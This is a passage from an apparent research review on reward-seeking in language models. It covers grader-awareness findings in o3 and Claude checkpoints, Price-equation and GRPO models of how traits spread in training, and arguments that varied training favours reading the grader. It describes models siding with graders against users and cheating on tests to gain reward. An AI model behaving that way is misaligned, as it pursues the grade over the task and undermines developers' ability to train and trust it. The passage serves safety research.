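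Another possible explanation is that, because the grader and the leadership belong to the same company, a model might treat what the company rewards as better evidence of what it really wants than what its leaders say. Such a model would side with the grader while trying to do what its developers want. This explanation applies less to the tests that set the grader against users, and the gap grew in those tests too.

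The experiment is good evidence that the late checkpoint was more disposed to follow the grader if it had a definite belief about what the grader rewards. It is weaker evidence of how often such beliefs guide the model in ordinary use. For evidence from inside other models, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the network's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the network was using that representation.

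The motive behind this disposition is harder to establish. Many people who read the late o3 checkpoint's reasoning concluded that the model was only seeking reward in the current episode. A commentary in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* replies that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is", because almost any question leads the model to reason at length about what is really being tested. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least roughly as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. All the o3 results also come from one training run, and a different seed might have produced a smaller or larger change.

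### How a trait can spread without being the target

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, but four checkpoints can't show how it would do so. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they have mostly made in words.

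Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the same question with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how much of a trait an answer shows, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term, a covariance, is positive when answers that show the trait gain probability. The second term measures changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. The sum of the two terms is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population.

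Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions that come with a user's hint. It follows the hint in half of its answers, and those are right 50 per cent of the time. Its other answers are right 30 per cent of the time, so 40 per cent are right overall. A training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.3 and of every wrong one by 0.8, which keeps the total at 1. The share of answers that follow the hint becomes

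0.25 × 1.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.525.

Hint-following has risen by 2.5 percentage points in one step, although the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Hint-following would have fallen if the other answers had been right more often than the hints.

Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using GRPO and arithmetic questions. Each run had 100 training steps, and the share of correct hints ranged from 10 to 90 per cent between runs. When at least half of the hints were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Doing the arithmetic would have earned up to twice as much reward as following hints that were right half the time. But the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any working, so following the hint was much easier for a network of that size.

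The equation closely matched the measured changes, but it is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities. Soubki and colleagues needed the model from after each step to compute ω, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened.

A forecast needs a rule for how training changes the probabilities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one for GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and those attempts score Ā above average, its log-weight grows in each batch by

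Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. This has the same form as the mixture equation of Barzdukas and colleagues. If attempts with the behaviour score g more than attempts without it, the log-odds of the behaviour grow at a rate of about 2κηgπ(1 − π). At a frequency of 50 per cent that is 25 times as fast as at 1 per cent, so a useful but rare behaviour can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. The *Beam* team found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted a behaviour's course through reinforcement learning more accurately.

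### Why variety can favour the grader

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail. The boundary between where it prevails and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

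The *Beam* rule gives a rough idea of why. Suppose that in each environment the model solves the task with a method specific to that environment in 10 per cent of its attempts, and by working out what the grader checks in 0.1 per cent. Both earn the same reward. Training improves each specific method only in its own environment, but it improves the model's ability to work out what graders check in all of them. If a fixed number of attempts is spread over M environments, each specific method improves in proportion to 0.10/M, and the ability to work out what graders check improves in proportion to 0.001.

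With 10 environments, each local method at first gains ten times as fast as grader-reading. With 100 they gain equally fast, and with 1,000 grader-reading gains ten times as fast. If grader-reading had started out one-tenth as common, they would have gained equally fast at 1,000 environments instead of 100.

The calculation assumes that grader-reading transfers fully from one environment to another and that local methods don't transfer at all. One commenter on *Physics of RL* wrote that reward-seeking is the path of least resistance if the advantage it gains from transferring outweighs the ease of learning local skills. Someone in another exchange there pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well too, and it isn't reward-seeking. Training on varied environments should favour anything general, including a tendency to do what the user asked.

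In the small games, variety in training made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, which was the coin in CoinRun and the cheese in the maze. Once the coin has moved, for example, the wall no longer predicts reward. These results are consistent with the hypothesis about reward-seeking, because in both cases variety favours whatever goes with reward in every environment.

No training environment can separate the grader's judgement from the reward, because that judgement is the reward. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will approve, and acts on that prediction, gets full reward in every environment a developer could add. Minimax regret training would not help either, because such a model never falls short of the best possible reward. Training with varied graders does penalize a model that guesses wrongly about what they check, but it probably teaches the model to guess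 better.

When doing the task and getting a good grade require different behaviour in training, the reward favours getting the good grade. If 2 per cent of environments have a test that a model can pass only by cheating, a model that tries to please the grader scores up to 0.02 more on average than one that does the task honestly. In CoinRun, an advantage no bigger than that made agents much less likely to ignore the coin, but here it favours the proxy, which is the grade.

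Better graders remove that advantage, which is a strong reason to build them, but even with a perfect grader, pleasing the grader and pursuing the intended goal earn the same reward. The model's tendencies before reinforcement learning may then decide which it learns, so Geodesic focuses on what a model learns in pretraining and early fine-tuning, before heavy reward training begins. Later safety training may help less than it appears to if it mainly teaches the model what graders reward in certain settings. Højmark and colleagues cite their earlier finding that training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

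Developers could instead measure reward-seeking at each checkpoint and change the training when it rises. A reader of the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it to compute rewards, so nothing has led models to treat the documents they train on as suspect. If a developer did reward models for a small gap, the measurement would become another grader that models are trained to satisfy.
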